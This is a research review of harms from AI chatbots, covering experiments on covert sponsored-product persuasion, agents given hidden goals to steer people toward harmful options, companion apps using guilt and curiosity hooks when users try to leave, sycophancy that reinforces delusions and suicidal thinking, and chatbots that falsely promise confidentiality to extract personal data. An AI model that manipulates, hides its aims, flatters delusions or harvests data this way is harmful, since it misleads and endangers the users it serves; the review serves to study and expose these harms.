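*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two experiments on how much difference it makes whether the chatbot itself promotes a product. In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models.

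The last column of the table shows how well participants could identify the promoted books. It is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
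| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people chose at random, 20% would pick a sponsored book. Moving from search to chat made little difference to how many people picked one, but telling the model to persuade them made a very large difference. Only 22.3% of the people in the persuasion group reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the model hid its intentions.

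The persuading models praised sponsored books lavishly, but success was more strongly linked to attaching warnings to rival books and to describing rivals briefly and flatly. The models rarely made things up, so checking such a conversation for false statements would miss most of the influence.

The labels may have helped a little. Salvi and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of 5 or 6 points. Even so, more than half of the people who received a warning and saw the labels chose a sponsored book.

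It is less clear that anyone was worse off. Because the software picked the sponsored books at random, they were on average as good as the others. Participants could exchange their book for $1 at the end, and those who had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. The stakes were also small. The average book cost $7.40, yet roughly two thirds of participants preferred the dollar. People choosing a mortgage would presumably be more careful, but a lender would also have more to gain from persuading them.

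ChatGPT's current ads look more like the neutral placement in this experiment than the persuading chatbot, so the 61.2% figure does not describe their effect. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the ads have not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak reassurance, since hardly anyone in the experiment noticed the placement. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 new markets* (2026), from the Chinese news site iFeng, reports that OpenAI began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers in September. If these agents talk to customers on a company's behalf, they could be much more like the persuading chatbot.

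Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products and reports that a short request for a table defeats the sponsored recommendation. This defence only helps users who suspect that a model may be favouring sponsored products.

### When the promoted option is worse

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. The financial decisions were about choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Each had one option that suited the imaginary buyer's needs and budget and three that were deliberately harmful. One showed signs of a scam, such as a very low price and almost no reviews. Another had needless features and exceeded the budget. The third looked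 cheap but required a subscription that eventually cost more than the buyer could afford.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a second manipulative agent had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

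| Agent | Money: switched to a harmful option | Money: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial switches: 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden goal. The gap is large either way.)

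Giving the agent the list of tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched. This suggests that giving a model the wrong goal would be enough to sway people, even if a company never taught it to manipulate. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent also had the tactics.

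Participants spent no real money and chose for an imaginary person whose needs the researchers had written, so they had less reason to resist than someone spending their own wages. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's hidden goal can change what people say they would choose, but we can't use it to estimate how much such an agent would cost its users.

### Advice, good and bad

Bad advice from a model can cost people money even when nobody intends it to. A model can get a fee or a tax rule wrong and state it as fluently as everything else. Users ask the model because they don't know the subject, which also makes it hard for them to catch the mistake. The loss may appear only months later, when it is hard to trace to one conversation.

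The results for the neutral agent give a rough idea of this risk. It was meant to help, yet people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of the financial cases. Some might have switched without any advice, since three of the four options were harmful, but the experiment had no group that decided alone to compare them with. (The studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which also covered financial decisions, did have a control group.) Still, 97.5% of participants in the financial scenarios called the neutral agent helpful, so many of those who made a worse choice must have been happy with the advice, which makes user satisfaction a poor test of financial advice.

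But the same agent moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, about six times as often as the manipulative agents did. Even without AI, people lose money to confusing contracts and persuasive sales staff, and many of them cannot afford an adviser. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a shopping assistant could find products that serve the buyer more than the retailer's profits, and could flag misleading claims.

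AI can also warn people about some scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three harmful-text filters on conversations they had generated with a model. The best, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the e-commerce scams, but only 0.4% of ordinary chats. It flagged just 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, all for the wrong reasons. Tax scams contain threats and urgent demands, whereas the early months of romance-baiting look like friendship. The filters also checked only one message at a time. A victim who described the whole relationship to a chatbot, including the investment, would give it much more information.

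AI advice could therefore save people more than AI persuasion costs them, but nobody has measured either total. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints was about $40,000, and a person who loses that much is not compensated when thousands of others pay less for a fitness tracker.

### Indirect losses

El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a mental health chatbot that advises an anxious user to avoid public places. The advice brings relief at first, because staying at home prevents the panic. The user then starts to avoid the bus, the office and meetings with colleagues, and eventually quits their job. Money need never come up in these conversations, and a filter for scams or sales talk would find nothing in them. The loss would not appear in the FBI's figures either, since no one committed a crime.

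This example is hypothetical, and there is little evidence for the whole chain of events. Tom Millar's case comes closest, because he spent his savings after praise from ChatGPT rather than a sales pitch.

Sabour and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could push people toward harmful responses to emotional problems, which is an early step in how persuasion could cost someone a job. One of their three emotional scenarios was about criticism at work, and the harmful responses included withdrawing from the problem. Across the three scenarios, people switched to a harmful response about three times as often with a manipulative agent as with the neutral one. Because the scenarios were imaginary, they can't show whether people would really have withdrawn or whether withdrawing would have cost them a job.

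## How can it damage mental health or create emotional dependence?

A third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The possible harms range from a time-consuming habit with little benefit to delusions and suicide. The evidence is best for the mildest harms, because researchers can ethically run a trial on whether people come to miss a chatbot, but for psychosis and suicide they have to rely on case reports, chat logs and lawsuits.

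### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an activity, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to do it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A gambler may feel driven to keep playing long after the game has stopped being fun. In severe addictions, people carry on despite serious damage to their lives. More often, the activity crowds out sleep, exercise or time with friends, as heavy phone use can.

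Developers may be encouraging this split unintentionally. They train models on human feedback that typically comes from short conversations, when a warm, chatty reply is most appealing. That feedback doesn't measure whether the user still enjoys the chatbot a month later, or is any better off.

Kirk and colleagues tested this with relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that act like a friend or partner, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or taking a personal interest in the user. They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these to shift the model's behaviour towards a particular trait. The altered state is *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the model's internal state, *v* is the vector and λ is the dose.

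The team made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal (λ = −1) through normal (λ = 0) to warmest (λ = 1). In a preliminary study with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with λ and the text stayed coherent. Users can't easily stop the behaviour by talking to the model, though they sometimes can when it comes from a written instruction.

The 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to a version once and returned a month later, for a total of 3,534. The researchers also randomly decided whether people discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations.

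In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Overall, they did not find the relationship-seeking versions any more helpful.

Wanting increased, however. Over the month, people reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions, and this gap widened. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about 6 points. These versions made people feel better understood on average, but that feeling declined over the four weeks even as people grew more attached, and it declined faster at higher doses. Excitement fades in human friendships too, but understanding usually deepens.

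Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to a version of it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the long or short study.

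Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends and found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. That figure means little by itself, because sorting people by the direction of two noisy trends will always put some in this group. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

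The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety. They lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points straight after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the policy conversations helped. People who had them ended up better off than people who had talked only once, while people who had emotional conversations ended up no different. The trial suggests that, in the general population, a few minutes a day with a friendly model can make people want more of it without improving their wellbeing.

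### Why a moderate dose had the strongest effect

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, as did engagement and the wish for a future AI companion. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A model that is effusive or describes experiences it can't have had may remind users that they are talking to a machine. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. People are also wary of overeager humans, so the drop may have had little to do with being reminded of a machine. The preliminary study makes it unlikely that garbled text caused the drop. Because the study tested only five doses, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

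Commercial models seem to be moving towards the peak of the curve. Kirk and colleagues had another model rate 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025, and relationship-seeking behaviour increased from year to year. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28. An extreme, clingy personality is therefore the wrong warning sign for developers to look for.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

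Another trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), measured how much time people chose to spend with a chatbot. In this joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

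People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier. They also socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonelier. Lonely people may have talked to it more, or something else, such as a breakup or losing a job, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavier use.

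Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for events during the study. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week might become lonelier and start chatting more, even though they were fine on the first day. Several of these explanations could also be true at once. The team cites research in which loneliness was both a cause and an effect of compulsive internet use.

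Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for either change. Usage was low, at an average of 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas Tom Millar sometimes talked to ChatGPT for 16 hours a day.

Among people with equal usage, those assigned a voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, though this advantage faded at high usage. But voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was probably keener on chatbots than someone who spoke for six minutes. Comparing people with equal usage therefore undoes some of the benefit of randomisation.

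The two trials partly disagree about emotional conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that they increased reliance on the AI, while Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations slightly reduced emotional dependence but slightly increased loneliness. The comparison groups may explain the difference, because Kirk's comparison group debated British policy, while Fang's could talk about anything, including their feelings. Fang's personal conversations also used daily prompts, such as one to reflect on gratitude, which may encourage less attachment than a conversation the user steers.

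A better test would randomly assign people to heavy use, light use or none, and follow them for longer than a month. Assigning someone to hours of daily companionship would raise ethical problems, but researchers could ask existing heavy users to cut down.

### When users try to leave

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to prolong conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when users say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye 11% to 23% of the time, and more often in long conversations.

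The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used one.

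These figures measure what Akbulut and colleagues call propensity. To measure efficacy, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion sent one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to "goodbye" | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
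|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people talking, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to complain. Guilt did not explain any of the effect, perhaps because people had spent only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently.

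In a sample of conversations that continued after participants said goodbye, 43% replied politely to the chatbot and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant reassured it, "You have been more than enough."

An extra minute or so of chat is a small harm, but these messages are a clear case of process harm because they work against a decision the user has just announced. It is less clear that anyone designed them. Users create the characters on some of the apps, and a model that has learned to play a clingy partner may generate pleas to stay without being instructed to. Under Klenk's definition, which requires only indifference to the user's reasons, the companies could be manipulating users whether or not they designed the messages. The companies may not benefit for long, since the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app in a final experiment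 by De Freitas and colleagues.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Emotional conversations with AI can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used a generative AI chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms afterwards than those on a waiting list. Fang and colleagues mention research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide.

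A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since some of the improvement may come from getting any attention at all or from expecting to get better. But many people who want therapy are on a waiting list or can't afford therapy, so their realistic alternative is going without it.

These benefits are compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no improvement in wellbeing. They recruited from the general population, where many people have little loneliness or depression to relieve, and used a general-purpose model not trained for therapy. They also saw an immediate lift in mood, which a shorter study might record as a benefit, but it faded over the weeks. Chatbots can therefore probably comfort lonely people for a while, and well-designed ones can probably reduce symptoms. It is unknown whether an ordinary companion app leaves a lonely person better off after a year.

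### How agreement can strengthen a delusion

The endless patience that makes a chatbot comforting to a lonely person can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. *Characterizing the spiral*, a clinical review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), proposes that three features of chatbots combine to strengthen delusions, which are fixed beliefs that people hold despite evidence against them. Chatbots mirror the user's way of writing, build new material from the user's own history and ideas, and tend towards sycophancy.

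Someone who half suspects that their neighbours are watching them might mention it to a chatbot, which agrees that the neighbours' behaviour is odd and suggests a reason. The user becomes surer and states the suspicion more firmly. Augustin and colleagues cite early evidence for both parts of this loop: sycophantic replies make people more certain of their beliefs, and models are more sycophantic when users sound certain. A friend would eventually object, get worried or end the conversation, any of which could break the loop.

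A chatbot can add to a user's beliefs as well as confirm them. Stein-Erik Soelberg asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. According to press reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, ChatGPT praised his "great eye" and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Soelberg later killed his mother and himself.

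Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 chat messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, though here too the cause could run either way, since people who are falling for a chatbot probably talk to it more.

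These 19 people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the study has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o, an older model, although the team also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 logs. The logs show how delusional conversations unfold, but not how often they happen or whether the chatbot started them.

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a psychotic episode, even with a transcript. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and had long conversations with ChatGPT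 about his spiritual awakening. It told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." It also gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

In hospital he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, giving ChatGPT's advice as one reason, and doctors detained him under mental health law. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He recovered over the following weeks, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and received treatment. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. It is more plausible that ChatGPT delayed his treatment by giving him a reason to refuse the medication.

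*AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that psychiatrists have long seen patients who believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages, and it treats delusions involving chatbots as part of the same pattern. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply when someone asks whether a message was about them. The commentary accepts that a fluent, responsive system makes it easier to see intention behind the words.

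Augustin and colleagues distinguish between cases where a chatbot worsens an existing illness and cases where it seems to set off delusions in a healthy person. They consider the second kind closer to being drawn into a cult or a conspiracy theory than to schizophrenia. They also say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Researchers have produced the spiral in simulated conversations, but they can't ethically try to produce it in people. Given the evidence for the individual steps, it would be surprising if chatbots never made delusions worse. It is much less certain that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

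### Suicidal thoughts

Therapists acknowledge a patient's pain while questioning the conclusions the patient draws from it. *Fatal deception* argues that chatbots tuned to satisfy users tend to acknowledge the pain without questioning the conclusions. If someone writes that their family would be happier without them, a reply that only expresses sympathy leaves the belief unchallenged. After weeks of such replies, the person could start to feel that another mind has considered the belief and accepted it.

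Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in their logs in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of cases. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time.

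These percentages come from too few people and messages to show how chatbots usually respond. But even a low rate of dangerous replies matters when a reply can lead to a death. Moore and colleagues also suggest that safeguards may weaken over long conversations, so a test that sends a model one alarming message could miss the problem.

Making chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all would be a poor solution. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients if done with care. Someone who confides in a chatbot late at night may have nobody else awake to talk to, and a good reply could get them to call for help.

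### The lawsuits

Families have brought many of the gravest cases to court. Their complaints are allegations, and a settlement doesn't establish whether they are true.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first such case to draw wide attention. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. In January 2026 she agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. The federal court in Florida then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time, Duffy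 reported for CNN. They did not disclose the terms, and the Florida case ended without a trial over what had caused Setzer's death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases against the company, including this one, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Four of the complaints also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

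The coordinated proceeding was still open in October 2026, with no reported verdict in Raine's case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on October 14, which the group expects to join the proceeding. One is over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. A separate federal wrongful-death case over two deaths is going ahead after a judge refused in April to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

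State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight more states did on October 14. The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. These claims are also untested.

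A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so some users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them. The families have a stronger argument where a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help or gave them dangerous information, because they can then identify a specific way it could have contributed to the death. A plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so a verdict against OpenAI would settle who is responsible for one death but wouldn't establish how often chatbots contribute to others.

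## How does AI get people to give up private information?

A chatbot can persuade someone to disclose personal information. It can also infer things the person never mentioned, such as their income or the city they live in. Later, the company that runs the chatbot, or an intruder, can use the conversation for purposes the person never intended. Only the disclosure involves persuasion, but how much harm it does depends largely on what the chatbot infers and how the conversation is later used.

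People share a lot of private information with chatbots without being persuaded to. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study of ChatGPT conversations in which users had shared private medical records and payslips. The paper's own experiment tested how much more a chatbot could get by asking.

### Asking directly or making friends

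Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each pairing one of four strategies with one of three freely available models. Participants could talk about anything. The researchers initially told them only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. At the end, they explained its real purpose and let participants withdraw their data. A separate model counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers.

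The last column of the table covers 40 participants who said they had given false details and whose answers contradicted the recruitment website's records or were obviously made up.

| Chatbot | What it did | Personal information collected | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted as usual | Least, mostly close to none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal details | Most | High | 16 |
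| Helpful first | Dealt with the user's request, then asked | About as much as the direct chatbot | High | 17 |
| Friendly | Also offered sympathy, told relatable stories and promised confidentiality | In between | Lowest of the three that sought data | 4 |

The three data-seeking chatbots asked for personal details at similar rates, so the differences in their results probably come mainly from how they asked. The direct and helpful-first chatbots may have had similar results because they behaved alike. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for details, though nobody had instructed it to.

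Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the helpful-first one. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." To protect themselves, many gave a false name or a vague answer, such as "a small city". Nobody reported discomfort with the friendly chatbot, though a few people found its stories inauthentic. Participants trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report lying to it.

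Zhan and colleagues consider friendliness the most effective strategy. The direct chatbot collected more information overall, so this is true only if an attacker also cares about honest answers and low suspicion. The trial doesn't show which chatbot collected the most true facts, but someone planning a fraud might well prefer a few reliable details from a trusting person to a longer list that includes false ones.

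King's College London reported in a press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more about themselves than ordinary ones. The multiple is so large partly because the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal information and collected almost none. The most common disclosures were also fairly mild. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned their health or income less often.

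The researchers also gave 50 other people a form instead of a chatbot, inviting them to enter personal details in exchange for a more personalised conversation. Only 12 entered anything, and the three who completed every field gave false information. Among people who talked to the largest model, 93% disclosed something to the friendly version and 97.5% to the helpful-first version. The comparison favours the chatbots a little, because the form stated that answering was optional and a form is easier to skip than a question in the middle of a conversation. These differences also help to explain why chatbots are good at collecting data.

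The friendly chatbot is fairly clearly manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because it promises confidentiality while gathering data for someone else. This misrepresents what will happen to the data in a way that is likely to make the user's decision worse. Sympathy alone would not count as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' term for this kind of harm is a process harm, and it applies even if nobody ever uses the information.

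Each conversation lasted one session, so the trial can't show what people would tell a chatbot after talking to it for months as a friend. Participants may also have trusted the chatbot because a university was running the study, although many lied to the direct chatbot. The models are now old, and the largest of the three collected the most data, so current models might collect even more.

Building such a chatbot is easy. A written instruction was enough to make each model collect personal data, despite its built-in safeguards. OpenAI's store already had more than three million custom chatbots when Zhan and colleagues wrote, and some can send what users type to outside companies.

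### Who discloses the most?

Loneliness could plausibly lead people to tell a chatbot more, because the friendly chatbot offered the kind of attention that lonely people lack. Zhan and colleagues did not test this, as they measured people's attitudes to privacy, security and returning favours, but not their loneliness.

Stress may also lead people to reveal more. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that stressed parents are twice as likely to tell AI assistants about their deepest family struggles. This is weak evidence about loneliness, since stressed parents aren't necessarily lonely. It also doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded anyone, because people under stress have more troubles to talk about.

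### Inferring what people leave out

Refusing to answer a question does not always keep the answer private. Language models learn from text how what people write relates to who they are. Someone who mentions a tram line, a school run and a local word for a bread roll reveals a lot about where they live and whether they have children. Zhan and colleagues cite research in which models such as GPT-4 worked out people's location, income, age and sex. They add that a model can sometimes identify people from incomplete or slightly inaccurate information, so the false names some participants gave may have protected them less than they thought.

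The researchers had this problem with their own data. Participants had agreed to let the team publish anonymized conversations. Replacing an address with a placeholder was easy. But someone might say that they finished a PhD in 2015, became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a company in 2023. Together, these individually harmless facts could lead a reader to that person's LinkedIn page. The team decided not to publish the conversations.

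In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) describes AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting secret information. She bases this on AISI's studies of social deduction games, in which players try to work out what others are hiding. The 16,000 human participants had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI.

Gausen did not say in the talk how large the AI's advantage was. A game like this also can't fully separate inference from persuasion, because a player may give the secret away under skilful questioning or let slip a detail that makes it easy to guess. The task could be easier outside the laboratory, because players know they have something to hide, while someone asking for a recipe isn't on guard. It could also be harder, because a player has to keep talking to a partner who is after their secret, and most chatbots have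 no such aim.

A model can infer private information without persuading anyone, but a persuasive chatbot makes this easier by keeping people talking, which gives the model more clues. The model can also use what it infers to choose its next question, though the experiments on political opinions suggest that personal data makes its arguments only slightly more persuasive.

### Where the conversations end up

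Most people who confide in a chatbot are dealing with a company that has no plan to defraud them. For these people, the risk depends on who else can read the conversation.

Intruders can get the private information people give an AI service if the company stores it badly. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the AI service 302.ai exposed private chats and business documents. The news site Cybernews discovered the exposure. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, as well as customer support logs about sex dolls. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the files, so it may be that no one was harmed.

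Other cases involve theft. Many apps send their users' text to a separate company that runs the model. Attackers stole text from three such companies, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects apps to models, dropped the three companies and stopped listing 125 connections as keeping no user data. Someone who had chosen an app because it promised to keep no data would have had no practical way to check that promise.

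The security firm Dragos found a way to detect, from outside AI companies, whether strangers read users' messages. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) explains that Dragos researchers sent about two million messages to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each message contained a unique web address and login details created for the test, so any stranger who used them must have got them from the message. Strangers opened the addresses and tried the logins. Dragos reports evidence of break-ins at AI companies and of companies reading customers' messages without permission. The method is convincing because an innocent explanation is hard to find, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary conversations strangers read.

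Chatbots from large companies can have security flaws too. In October 2026 the security firm Parameter Labs reported a flaw in the web version of ChatGPT, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). An attacker could have copied all of a user's private chats if the user opened a link to a shared conversation while logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after the report. The researchers had tried the attack only on their own test accounts, and no other users' chats are known to have leaked.

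A conversation can also reach other people without a security breach. Tech Times UK points out that employers may see it through workplace software, courts may obtain it as evidence, and users may publish it by sharing a link. Companies can also use it for advertising. ChatGPT's ads can draw on past chats if the user has personalisation switched on, so someone who asks about baby names in March might see an advertisement for prams in May.

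### Harm that comes later, or to someone else

When someone tells a chatbot a secret, usually nothing bad happens at first. They may get good advice and feel better. Harm requires a second event, such as a theft, a court case or a change in the company's policy, which may come years later, when the person's circumstances may be different. A remark about drinking too much might seem unimportant to a single person of 25 but matter a great deal in a custody dispute ten years later.

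Training can further delay the harm, because companies may use conversations to improve their models, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Zhan and colleagues cite research that got GPT-2, a much older model, to reproduce names and phone numbers it had learned in training.

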